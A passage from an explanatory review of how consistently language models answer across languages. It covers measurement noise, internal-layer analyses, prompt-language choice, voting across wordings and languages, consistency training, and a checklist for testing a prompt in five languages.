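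The translation step adds its own noise, which Gupta and colleagues estimated by translating English answers into ten languages and back, then comparing them with the originals. A perfect process would score 1, but the scores ranged from 0.86 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish. A gap of a few points between Tamil and Spanish could therefore arise even if the model gave equally consistent answers in both.

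Subtracting these losses from the main results would be wrong, because the round trip uses two translations and the measure uses only one. Part of the loss may also come from the model that extracts and checks the claims. On the other hand, a clumsy Tamil answer may be harder to translate than text that began as fluent English.

Gupta and colleagues report low consistency across 30 languages, especially in certain language families and scripts and in languages absent from a model's training data. The commercial models of the time were more consistent than the open ones. Their method treats the English answer as the standard, so a correct Hindi answer loses points when the English answer is wrong.

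They also compared how much empathy the models expressed in replies to people seeking support. Three classifiers were used to detect different signs of empathy, and two replies counted as consistent only if all three labels matched. The classifiers were between 87% and 96% accurate on English text. If their errors were independent, two replies with the same true labels would match only about 56% of the time. Similar replies probably lead to similar errors, which would raise that figure, but classifier errors could still explain much of a low consistency score for empathy.

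### The same answer for different reasons

Two answers can agree even when their explanations differ. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in seven languages. It uses 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and compares only pairs in which both final answers were correct.

Their method splits each explanation into steps and uses an embedding model to find the closest match for every step in the other explanation. Some language pairs have higher similarity scores than others even for unrelated sentences, so the raw scores need adjusting:

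adjusted similarity = (raw similarity − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Raw similarity is rescaled using a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the average similarity between sentences about different problems, and the ceiling is a high value reached by sentences and their translations. If the floor is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.9, a raw similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.67. Averaging the best matches in both directions gives a structural similarity between 0 and 1. A separate score, from −1 to 1, measures whether matching steps come in the same order.

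Sun and colleagues report structural similarity from 0.50 to 0.63 and an order score from 0.31 to 0.47. Whole-text similarity, which compares each explanation as a single block, was higher, from 0.77 to 0.86. The gap between whole-text and structural similarity is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different embedding models and only one is adjusted, so Sun and colleagues rely on ranks. Between 52% and 67% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were outside the top quarter for structural similarity. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 75%, so they are related, but not closely.

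Explanations can also vary within a single language, so Sun and colleagues paraphrased the questions in English as a control and compared the two English explanations. In every combination tested, the two matched each other more closely than an English explanation matched its counterparts in other languages. Changing the language therefore causes more variation than rewording does. The control does not show how much of the extra variation comes from translation errors, which an English paraphrase would not contain. The gap between whole-text and structural similarity also appeared within English, so it is not a multilingual effect.

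Comparisons between models are less reliable because each model's results cover a different set of pairs. On the exam questions, 81% of Claude Opus 4.6's possible pairs passed the checks, but only 45% of Qwen3-32B's did. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Their results matter most to people who read the explanation, such as students or auditors.

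### What happens inside the model

Lim and colleagues looked for the cause of inconsistency in the model's internal layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final calculation to earlier layers to show which words their intermediate results most resemble. They used it to compare the probability of each answer option in the prompt's language with that of its English translation.

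In smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, the middle layers favoured the English versions even when the prompt was in another language. Larger models, such as Gemma 2 27B, favoured the language of the prompt more. Lim and colleagues argue that processing many languages in a shared, English-like space lets a model use what it learned in any of them, whereas processing each language separately keeps that knowledge apart.

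The correlations partly support this. On HellaSwag, the more separately the Qwen 2.5 models processed a language, the less consistent its answers were with those in other languages, with correlations of about −0.9 at three, seven and 32 billion parameters. On Belebele, the correlation was −0.4 for the smallest model and zero for the largest. Large models may have enough knowledge stored in each language to rely less on sharing between languages. Goldman and colleagues' results fit this account, since transfer in the Qwen 2.5 family improved little beyond 14 billion parameters while overall success kept rising.

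Tokenisation could affect these correlations. Lim and colleagues adjusted the probability of each option for its number of tokens, which can favour words split into many tokens. A language with many such words might then appear to be processed more separately than it is. Tokenisation would not explain the difference between small and large Gemma models, because they share a tokeniser.

Lim and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the model's internal processing. They calculated the average difference between its internal vectors for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added this difference while the model answered new questions in that language. Shifting Gemma 2 2B's vectors towards English made its answers more accurate and more consistent with its English ones, while shifting them the other way reduced both accuracy and consistency. In Qwen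 2.5 32B, however, shifting the vectors towards English could raise consistency but lower accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

Ai and colleagues also copied internal values from the all-English sentence into the mixed-language one. This improved consistency in their small Llama model but not in the larger one. In the two other types of model, it worked better at larger sizes. Separate processing therefore seems to be one cause of inconsistency, mainly in smaller models, but neither study explains why the largest models still give inconsistent answers.

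### Whether answers should match

Gupta and colleagues argue that consistency is valuable in itself, because people need to be able to predict how a system will behave, especially in healthcare and law. It is also unfair if a Hindi speaker receives a shorter and less accurate answer than an English speaker. On this view, any difference in substance between answers in different languages counts as a fault until someone shows otherwise.

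The opposing view is that a good answer depends on who is asking, and the language of the question gives some information about that. For example, in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended breast screening every two years from the age of 40, while the National Health Service in England invited women every three years from the age of 50. "When should I start breast screening?" therefore has more than one correct answer, and a model that gave the American answer in every language would be consistent but often wrong.

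Making answers consistent across languages can also mean matching them to the English answer. Lim and colleagues warn that English-centred methods could reinforce cultural biases when the task is not pure reasoning. English is also not always the better source of facts. Diskind and colleagues describe a question in Italian about where an Argentine lawyer earned his degree. When the model worked through English, it named the University of Buenos Aires. When it selected Spanish instead, it gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata.

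The screening example also shows that language is a weak guide to location, because both of those correct answers are for English speakers. Someone who asks in Spanish may live in Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. Language is a reasonable clue when nothing else is available, but a model that relies on it without saying so could give a migrant advice for the wrong country.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question states its context. For example, Goldman and colleagues' annotators changed a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* to specify the Israeli version. A medical evaluator could ask about screening in England and in the United States, each in English and in Spanish. The answer should change with the country but not with the language. If the question names no country, a better test is whether the model asks for one or states which country its advice applies to.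 Other medical questions, such as whether antibiotics cure a cold, don't need this context because the correct answer is no everywhere.

Local adaptation also does little to justify the differences that Barmettler found. All Swiss voters face the same ballot, and the models' shifts between German and French did not follow the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (correlation −0.23, not statistically significant). With 48 proposals, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but nothing in it suggests that Mistral's or Llama's votes changed to reflect the views of each language's speakers.

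## Reducing unwanted variation

Anyone who writes a prompt can easily change its wording or language. Someone who runs the software around the model can also ask each question several times and combine the answers. A developer with access to the model's weights can train it to answer more consistently. It makes sense to try these remedies in that order, but only after fixing translation errors and faulty parsing, because these errors can make a useless change look helpful.

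### The language of the instruction

Recent studies disagree about whether to write prompts in English or in the user's language, partly because they changed different parts of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* changed only the system prompt and left the questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French or Hindi. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled system prompts on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 50.3% with English system prompts and 51.0% with system prompts in the language of the question. Accuracy varied significantly more across languages with English system prompts, but few users would notice the difference, because the standard deviation was about 10.4 points instead of 10.0.

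Translating the question itself can matter much more. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.5% of the original questions correctly but only 36.4% of their English translations. The question writers had deliberately left out explicit hints about the culture, so the language was often a clue to the country. For example, translating a Kazakh question about a bus fare into English removes the clue that it probably concerns Kazakhstan.

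Annotators checked the translations, so serious errors are unlikely to explain the whole loss. English searches may also have found fewer local pages, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. Adding the country's name to both versions would show how much of the eight-point gap comes from the missing clue. The comparison covers only one model in one configuration.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a culturally sensitive detail in a request about something else, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. Across seven countries, the average detection rate was 47.5% whether the prompts were in the local language or English. The rate was 0.9 to 6.3 points higher with local-language prompts in France, Germany and Spain, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher with English prompts in India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye.

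Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the commentary on non-European customs is in English, so an English prompt may help a model recall it. The pattern could still be a coincidence. If the seven differences were in random order, the three European countries would all fall at one end or the other about 6% of the time. Each country's 100 scenarios also cover only 20 customs or laws.

The strongest result in favour of English prompts comes from *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to predict how people from a given culture would feel in a particular situation. On Japanese items with images, Gemma 3 27B was right 44.1% of the time with English prompts and 30.5% with Japanese ones. Dai and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to its dominance in training data, but that does not explain why Arabic prompts also beat Japanese ones on the same items,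 at 39.3%. The Japanese prompt itself may be at fault, because the model had to choose from 14 emotions and one badly translated label could affect hundreds of answers.

None of these results justifies translating users' questions into English by default. Even for maths problems, which contain few cultural clues, the benefit can be small. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026), three Qwen2.5 models translated each problem into English before solving it. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.4 points, but the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 11.4%.

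A safer starting point is to leave the question in the user's language, name the country where it matters, and test the instruction in both languages. The test requires one good translation per language and a second run of the same questions. Changing the instruction language has worked if accuracy rises, or stays the same while answers become more stable, on questions not used to choose the language.

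### Searching for a better prompt

The evaluator can also let a program search for a system prompt that works well in several languages. This addresses variation from the wording of the instruction, and may reduce differences between languages if some instructions suit only one of them. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* started with 10,000 short components, such as "Let's think step by step" or an instruction to act as a mathematician. It combined them at random into 1,000 prompts and scored each one on exam questions, maths problems and moral judgements. The score was

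0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − accuracy variance) + 0.125 × consistency + 0.125 × (1 − length variance)

with every quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of questions with the same answer in all five languages. The two variances measure how much accuracy and answer length differ between languages.

Testing every candidate on the large models would take too much computation, so the researchers trained a small model to predict their scores. A genetic algorithm then altered a set of prompts, kept the ones with the best predicted scores, and repeated this 25 times. The search took about 20 hours on four GPUs for each large model and used only English system prompts. The table compares the random prompts with the ten highest-ranked prompts from each round.

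| Model | Accuracy | Same answer in all five languages | Accuracy variance across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.1% → 62.1% | 25.4% → 31.1% | 0.011 → 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% → 41.6% | 12.5% → 21.3% | 0.016 → 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4% → 69.8% | 41.6% → 46.2% | 0.005 → 0.005 |

These gains look large partly because the baseline was random prompts, many of which contained distracting instructions such as "answer like Shakespeare". The improvement over a short, sensible prompt could be much smaller. Some results got worse. Gemma's accuracy on moral judgements fell from 66.9% to 64.0%, and Llama's consistency on maths problems fell from 2.7% to 1.1%.

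The score measures answer length in tokens, and the same answer usually takes more tokens in Hindi than in English. A prompt can therefore lose points because of the tokeniser, even when the model reasons the same way in both languages. Counting the steps in each answer instead would avoid this.

Some prompt components may be worth leaving out. Instructions about which language or languages to use had the strongest association with lower accuracy, more than twice that of any other type. This group includes both requests to answer in the language of the question and requests to translate the question into several languages and combine the insights, so it is unclear which kind accounts for the association. Instructions to reason step by step had a small positive association with accuracy.

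A prompt optimised for one model may not suit another. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rank correlation between the best prompts was 0.70 for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, but only 0.28 for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison after changing models and include the old prompt and a plain one. If consistency rises, Diskind and colleagues' test can show whether it rose more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

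### Choosing the language for each question

Since no single language is best for every task, software can decide for each question whether to add an English translation. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested two such methods on multiple-choice questions in nine languages, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They kept the instructions in English and presented the content in its original language, in English, or in both.

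Their first method, ROUTEGATE, relies on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen option. Confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

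where group b contains nᵦ of the N answers. The model's middle layers were often better calibrated than its last one. ROUTEGATE therefore works as follows.

1. The model answers the question in its original language.
2. The software averages the option probabilities from the best-calibrated layers, which gives a second opinion at almost no extra cost.
3. If the last layer's confidence is low, or the second opinion is confident and different, the software asks again with both the original text and the English translation.

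The second method, SEQGATE, decides for a whole group of languages instead of for each question. It calculates a risk score by multiplying the share of questions the model fails in every language mode, the model's worst calibration error in any layer, and a measure of how certain the model usually is. For high-risk groups, the model reasons in the original language, then in English, and then reconciles the two. The next table shows accuracy for groups of low- and medium-resource languages. The best fixed choice is whichever of the three language modes scored highest.

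| Test, model and language group | Original language only | Best fixed choice | ROUTEGATE | SEQGATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Llama, low | 44.6% | 44.6% (original) | 55.2% | 69.7% |
| Belebele, Qwen, low | 46.0% | 85.4% (English) | 71.1% | 83.6% |
| Belebele, Qwen, medium | 66.3% | 86.6% (English) | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Llama, low | 23.5% | 33.7% (both) | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Qwen, low | 28.6% | 44.6% (both) | 38.0% | 51.4% |

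Mitra and Agrawal report that SEQGATE gains 25 to 37.7 points over using the original language alone on Belebele's low-resource languages. For Qwen, however, using English did better than either method. SEQGATE's advantage is clearer on the harder exam questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite, though for Llama it is less than half a point.

Llama's Belebele scores with English prompts also need an explanation, as they fall from 81.8% for the high-resource group to 44.3% for the low-resource group. The questions are the same in every language, so a fully English prompt should score about the same whichever language it replaces. Qwen's scores with English stay close, at 87.7%, 86.6% and 85.4% for the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. Some of the prompts may have been only partly translated, or Llama may have given invalid answers. Mitra and Agrawal print two examples of blank or invalid answers to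 English prompts, but do not name the model. SEQGATE's 25-point gain for Llama may therefore come partly from fixing a problem unrelated to the choice of language.

Both methods need a translation of the content, a small set of questions with known answers for tuning, and access to the model's internal layers, which rules out most commercial systems. The low-resource group contained only Urdu and Yoruba. Anyone who adopts such a method should compare it with the best fixed language, and count both the right answers it makes wrong and the wrong answers it corrects.

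### Combining several wordings

If small changes of wording change the answer, the software can ask the question in several ways and combine the results. With access to probabilities, it averages them for each option:

P̄(a) = (1/k) Σ P(a | qᵥ), over wordings v = 1 to k

Suppose three Spanish wordings of the plant question give "light" probabilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65, and "salt" probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25. The second wording alone would produce the wrong answer, but averaging all three gives 0.58 for "light" and 0.32 for "salt". If the system returns only text, the software can take the majority answer instead.

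Suppose a model has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it for 80% of wordings, with each wording independent of the others. The answers to two wordings then differ 32% of the time. The majority answer over three wordings is the usual one about 90% of the time, so the majority answers from two separate sets of three differ only about 19% of the time. Taking a majority requires three times as many requests, but somewhat less than three times the computation if the model can reuse its processing of a long shared text.

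Combining the answers to several wordings of a prompt makes the result more stable, but the most common answer may still be wrong. Combining also does little about translation errors if all the wordings come from one translation and share its mistake, so it helps to use wordings from two translators. To test the method, the evaluator can write six wordings, divide them into two sets of three, and combine the answers within each set. The evaluator can then compare the flip rate between the two combined answers with the flip rate between single wordings, and check that accuracy has not fallen.

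Benchmark publishers can use the same idea without changing how the model answers. If they report average accuracy over several wordings, the score depends less on any one of them. They should still report the individual scores beside the average, because an ordinary user sees the effect of only one wording.

### Voting across languages

Voting across languages addresses inconsistency between a model's answers in different languages. The software translates the question into several languages, asks the model in each, converts the answers to the same format and returns the most frequent one. Using five languages requires up to four translations of the question and five answers, so translation mistakes can affect the vote.

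If a model is right 70% of the time in each of five languages, and its errors are independent, a majority vote across the languages is right about 84% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, because much of what the model knows in each language comes from overlapping sources. Suppose the model has a misconception on a fifth of questions and is right only 10% of the time in each language on those, but 85% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but if all the wrong answers to a question are the same, the majority vote is right only 78% of the time. On the questions with a misconception, voting reduces accuracy from 10% to less than 1%.

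Voting across languages can spread an error to a language where the model would have been right. In Diskind and colleagues' example of the Argentine lawyer, a vote would replace the correct Spanish answer if the answers in the other languages matched the English one. Such errors are especially likely for facts that are well documented in only one language. A system could give more weight to the language most closely connected with the subject, but it would first have to identify that language reliably.

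Voting also hides disagreement, which is a warning that an answer may be wrong. The software should record how the votes split and, for important questions, pass close votes to a person. Voting is unsuitable for questions whose answer should depend on the country, unless every version of the question names the same country.

Repeated sampling in a single language can also improve accuracy, so a test of multilingual voting needs it as a control. Elhady and colleagues had Qwen2.5 1.5B answer maths problems in the original language up to 32 times and took the most common answer. Average accuracy rose from 33.0% with one answer to 35.1% with eight and 37.7% with 32. To show that the languages themselves help, a vote over eight languages would need to be more accurate than a vote over eight answers in one language. The evaluator should report separately how often the wrong answers agree, since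 a rise in agreement means that errors have spread.

### Training for agreement across languages

Developers can train a model to answer consistently so that users don't have to pay for repeated requests. In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment, fine-tuning on varied token splits raised scores, but unusual splits still lowered them by the same proportion as before. Elhady and colleagues instead trained models to agree with their own answers in other languages. Their method needs only English questions, without answers.

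1. The model translates each English question into the other languages.
2. It writes 32 solutions to the question in each language.
3. A program extracts the final numbers and counts how often each one occurs.
4. These counts give a target distribution, q, which states how probable each answer is.
5. Each solution receives a reward of log q(y), where y is its final answer, so common answers earn more than rare ones.
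6. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO adjusts the model to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

The target distribution can come from the same language, from English or from all languages pooled. If p(y | l) is the share of solutions in language l that end in y, and L is the number of languages, the English and pooled targets are

English: q(y) = max(p(y | English), 0.01)

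pooled: q(y) = (1/L) Σ p(y | l), over all languages l

The minimum of 0.01 prevents an infinite penalty for an answer that never occurs in English. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model writes only ten solutions in each of three languages. Eight of the English solutions, seven of the Spanish and three of the Swahili give 18, and the rest give 20. The table shows the rewards for the Swahili solutions.

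| Target | Share of 18 in the target | Reward for 18 | Reward for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| English | 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| All three pooled | 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Using Swahili as its own target would reinforce the wrong answer. The English and pooled targets both favour the right answer, the English target more strongly. But if most of the English solutions had given 20, training on the English target would have pushed every language towards that error. In a pooled target, the other languages' answers can outweigh the English answer, whether it is wrong or right.

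Elhady and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 GSM8K questions and tested them on MGSM. The next table gives average accuracy over English and ten other languages.

| Target | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Same language | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| All languages pooled | 40.9% | 59.6% |

Agreement within each language provides most of the gain for the smaller model but less than a third for the larger one, so using other languages clearly matters for the larger model. The differences between the English and pooled targets are small enough that they could be chance, since Elhady and colleagues report only one result for each. They prefer the pooled target because it doesn't require English to be the model's best language.

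With the pooled target, the 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 55.2% to 76.9%. Fine-tuning it on long English solutions gave almost the same average, 75.6%, but that model used about three times as many tokens per answer. Gains on three other sets of questions were smaller, at 3.4 to 6.2 points for the largest model.

The improvement was also uneven, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. The seven-billion-parameter model became slightly worse in Swahili, and the gap between English and its weakest language grew from 60 to 64 points.

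Part of the gain may come from training the model to format its answers more clearly, which makes them easier to parse. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% in Spanish and 37.4% in Russian, lower than the 48.8% and 46.5% of the much smaller model. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at maths in those languages, so the program that extracted its answers may have missed some. Scoring a sample of answers from before and after training by hand would settle this.

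The more serious risk is that the model becomes consistently wrong. The reward depends only on how common an answer is, so nothing corrects an error that the languages share. The model's translation errors can make this worse. If the model mistranslates a number into Swahili, a solution that correctly follows the Swahili text receives a lower reward than one that matches the other languages.

Elhady and colleagues show that agreement increased within and between languages, but their measure counts repeated wrong answers as agreement too. Accuracy also rose, so most of the change was probably beneficial. They do not report whether the remaining wrong answers became more alike. The model's outputs became less varied during training, which would make it harder to detect doubtful answers by sampling several times.

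A developer can check for this by calculating the share of all answer pairs that agree on a wrong answer, before and after training. A rise is a warning, even if overall agreement improves. Including some questions with verified answers in the training could help correct shared errors.

The method takes more computation than editing a prompt. At each of 160 training steps, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 prompts, for a total of about 1.6 million. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and questions that have the same answer in every language. Developers would therefore need to remove questions about local law or customs from the training set, or state the country in each one.

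### A checklist for a prompt in five languages

Suppose a shop wants to release a prompt that sorts customer messages into refunds, deliveries, faulty products and other matters. It will use the prompt in English, Spanish, German, Hindi and Turkish.

1. **Decide what should stay the same.** A message about a late parcel should get the same label in every language. If the prompt also gives refund deadlines, it should state the customer's country, because Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico may have different rights.
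2. **Collect the test messages.** The shop gathers 600 real messages in each language, and speakers of the language label them. It uses 300 to choose the prompt and keeps 300 for a final check. It also has people translate 100 messages into all five languages to test cross-lingual consistency.
3. **Set the requirements before seeing any results.** The shop requires accuracy within five points of English, at least 98% readable answers, and no more than 8% of labels changing between wordings.
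4. **Prepare the prompt.** The shop writes four English wordings, and two translators per language each translate two of them. Other speakers check for errors and confirm that the four labels still have distinct meanings. A programmer tests the parser on accents, local numerals and labels in the wrong language.
5. **Check the token counts.** Long Hindi messages may cost more or exceed a length limit. The shop also adds a few typing errors and missing accents that customers are likely to produce.
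6. **Run the comparison.** Outside English, the shop tests each wording with both an English and a local-language instruction. Two runs of every prompt show how many labels change by chance. With 300 messages, four wordings, two runs and nine combinations of message and instruction language, this takes 21,600 answers.

The following invented results are for instructions in the language of the message.

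| | English | Spanish | German | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 91% | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| Readable answers | 100% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Labels that change between identical runs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Labels that change between wordings | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 13% |

7. **Find the cause before choosing a remedy.** Hindi fails all three requirements, but 9% of its answers are unreadable. The shop asks for a number from 1 to 4 instead of a Hindi label and repeats the test. Readable answers rise to 99%, accuracy to 90%, and the share of changing labels falls to 7%, so Hindi needs nothing more.
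8. **Try the cheapest remedy first.** Turkish answers are readable, and its translations have no marked errors. An English instruction reduces changing labels only to 11%. The shop then adds two more checked Turkish wordings, which makes six. A majority vote over three wordings reduces changing labels to 7% when the shop compares two separate sets of three, at triple the cost for Turkish messages alone.
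9. **Repeat the test on the messages set aside.** A change rate of 7% from one pair of prompts and 300 messages has a margin of error of about three points either way, so Turkish could still exceed the limit. The shop can test more messages or accept that uncertainty openly. It also looks at the 100 translated messages and counts how often two languages agree on a wrong label.
10. **Release the prompt with a record of the test.** The record gives the model's version, the exact prompts, the translators' corrections and the results for each language. The shop repeats steps 5 to 9 whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and each month has a speaker of each language check a sample of real messages.
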